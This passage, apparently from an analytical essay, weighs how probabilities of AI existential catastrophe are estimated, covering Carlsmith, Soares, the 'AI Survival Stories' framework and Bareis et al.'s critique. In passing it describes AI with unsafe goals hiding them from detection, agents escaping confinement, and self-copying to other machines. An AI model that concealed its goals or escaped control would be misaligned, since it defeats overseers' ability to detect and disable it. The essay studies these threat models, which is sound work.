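Carlsmith replies that people who estimate the conclusion directly can make the opposite mistake by overlooking things that would have to happen first. He also rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5%. This only weakly confirms the first estimate, because he had tried to make the two versions consistent.

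Other critics object to how Carlsmith divided up the question. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* argues that this division leads readers to ask whether people will avoid a catastrophe, when they should ask whether people will reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Nate Soares (So8res, 2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, because he thinks most outcomes are disastrous and only a narrow course avoids them. But this reasoning can lead to the same error in reverse, since a long list of things that must all go right makes safety look nearly impossible.

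Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne offer a more balanced check in *AI Survival Stories*. They identify four ways humanity might survive: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful, a ban prevents this, the AI's goals keep it from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. To estimate the risk, they judge how likely each safeguard is to fail, assuming the earlier ones have failed.

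Someone who expects neither scientific barriers nor a ban must therefore rely on safe goals and detection. To keep the risk at 1%, safe goals would have to work 90% of the time, and detection would have to work in 90% of the cases where the goals were unsafe. Cappelen and colleagues think that ruling out any significant risk takes unreasonable confidence. It is harder to be confident about detection than about safe goals, because an AI with unsafe goals would have a reason to hide them, and OpenAI took days to notice agents that made little effort to hide.

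### Can a long list make any risk look large?

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error. If someone slightly overestimates the chance of each item on a long list of ways for a disaster to happen, the combined estimate can become very large. Twenty independent routes with a true chance of 0.5% each have a combined chance of about 10%. Someone who guesses 3% for each, which sounds just as modest, gets 46%.

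In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger describe several dozen ways AI could cause a global catastrophe, and think the number they found suggests there are more. They leave the relative probabilities to future work. Their list is useful for finding neglected dangers, but its length doesn't show that the total danger is large.

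The objection applies only if the estimates are too high, as the essay that proposed it acknowledges. It is also weaker against Sotala's map, which has just three main routes. Overestimating the routes can inflate the final figure by only a limited amount, because they all belong to one premise. In the example with invented numbers, making the AI certain to become free raises the chance of catastrophe only from 0.7% to 2%.

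That limit also restricts what the argument from many routes can prove. Someone could accept every route and still think a catastrophe very unlikely, because they doubt that an AI would have the motive or that people would let it continue.

### Numbers without data

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate any of these probabilities. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that such calculations were very common. They warn that numbers carry "an aura of perceived objectivity" and give authority to whoever produces them.

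Carlsmith accepts much of this. He calls his figures unstable and says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had in mind. He still prefers numbers to phrases like "significant risk", because two people can agree on the phrase while one means 1% and the other 50%. His exchange with the superforecasters supports this preference, since without numbers nobody could have seen that he and they nearly agreed about the trillion dollars of damage.

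Some results also depend on fewer guesses than others. In the invented example, perfect confinement removes a fifth of the risk whether the other premises multiply to 0.02 or to 0.2, because that fraction depends only on the figures for the three routes and the assumption that the routes are independent. The 0.7% depends on every guess, so nobody should quote it as an estimate.

### Unsupported background assumptions

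Bareis and colleagues' more serious criticism is that almost none of the papers discussed the conditions that AI development depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics. Most treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. Bareis and colleagues would rather study how companies and governments build AI into society now, and they worry that speculation about extinction distracts from present harms.

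The criticism fits Barrett and Baum's model fairly well. Whether an AI could improve itself into a superintelligence depends partly on hardware and money, but the model treats most of this as a single yes-or-no condition. The philosopher David Thorstad, in one of the few papers that Bareis and colleagues praise, argues that physical limits and scarce resources would eventually slow this self-improvement.

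It fits the routes to freedom less well. Voluntary release depends on competition, profit and law, and effective control depends on how managers and officials behave, so analyzing either has to start with the social conditions that Bareis and colleagues want people to study. The third premise also doesn't require runaway self-improvement, since one of Sotala's crucial capabilities could be enough for a catastrophe.

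The review also drew on only two databases, which Bareis and colleagues searched in September 2024, before any of the incidents of 2026. It left out the reports and blog posts where much of the debate takes place. Researchers have since examined some of the material conditions directly, for example by measuring what it takes for a model to copy itself to another machine. They have much less evidence about whether any AI will have a lasting hostile motive, and learning more about chips and data centres would not provide it.
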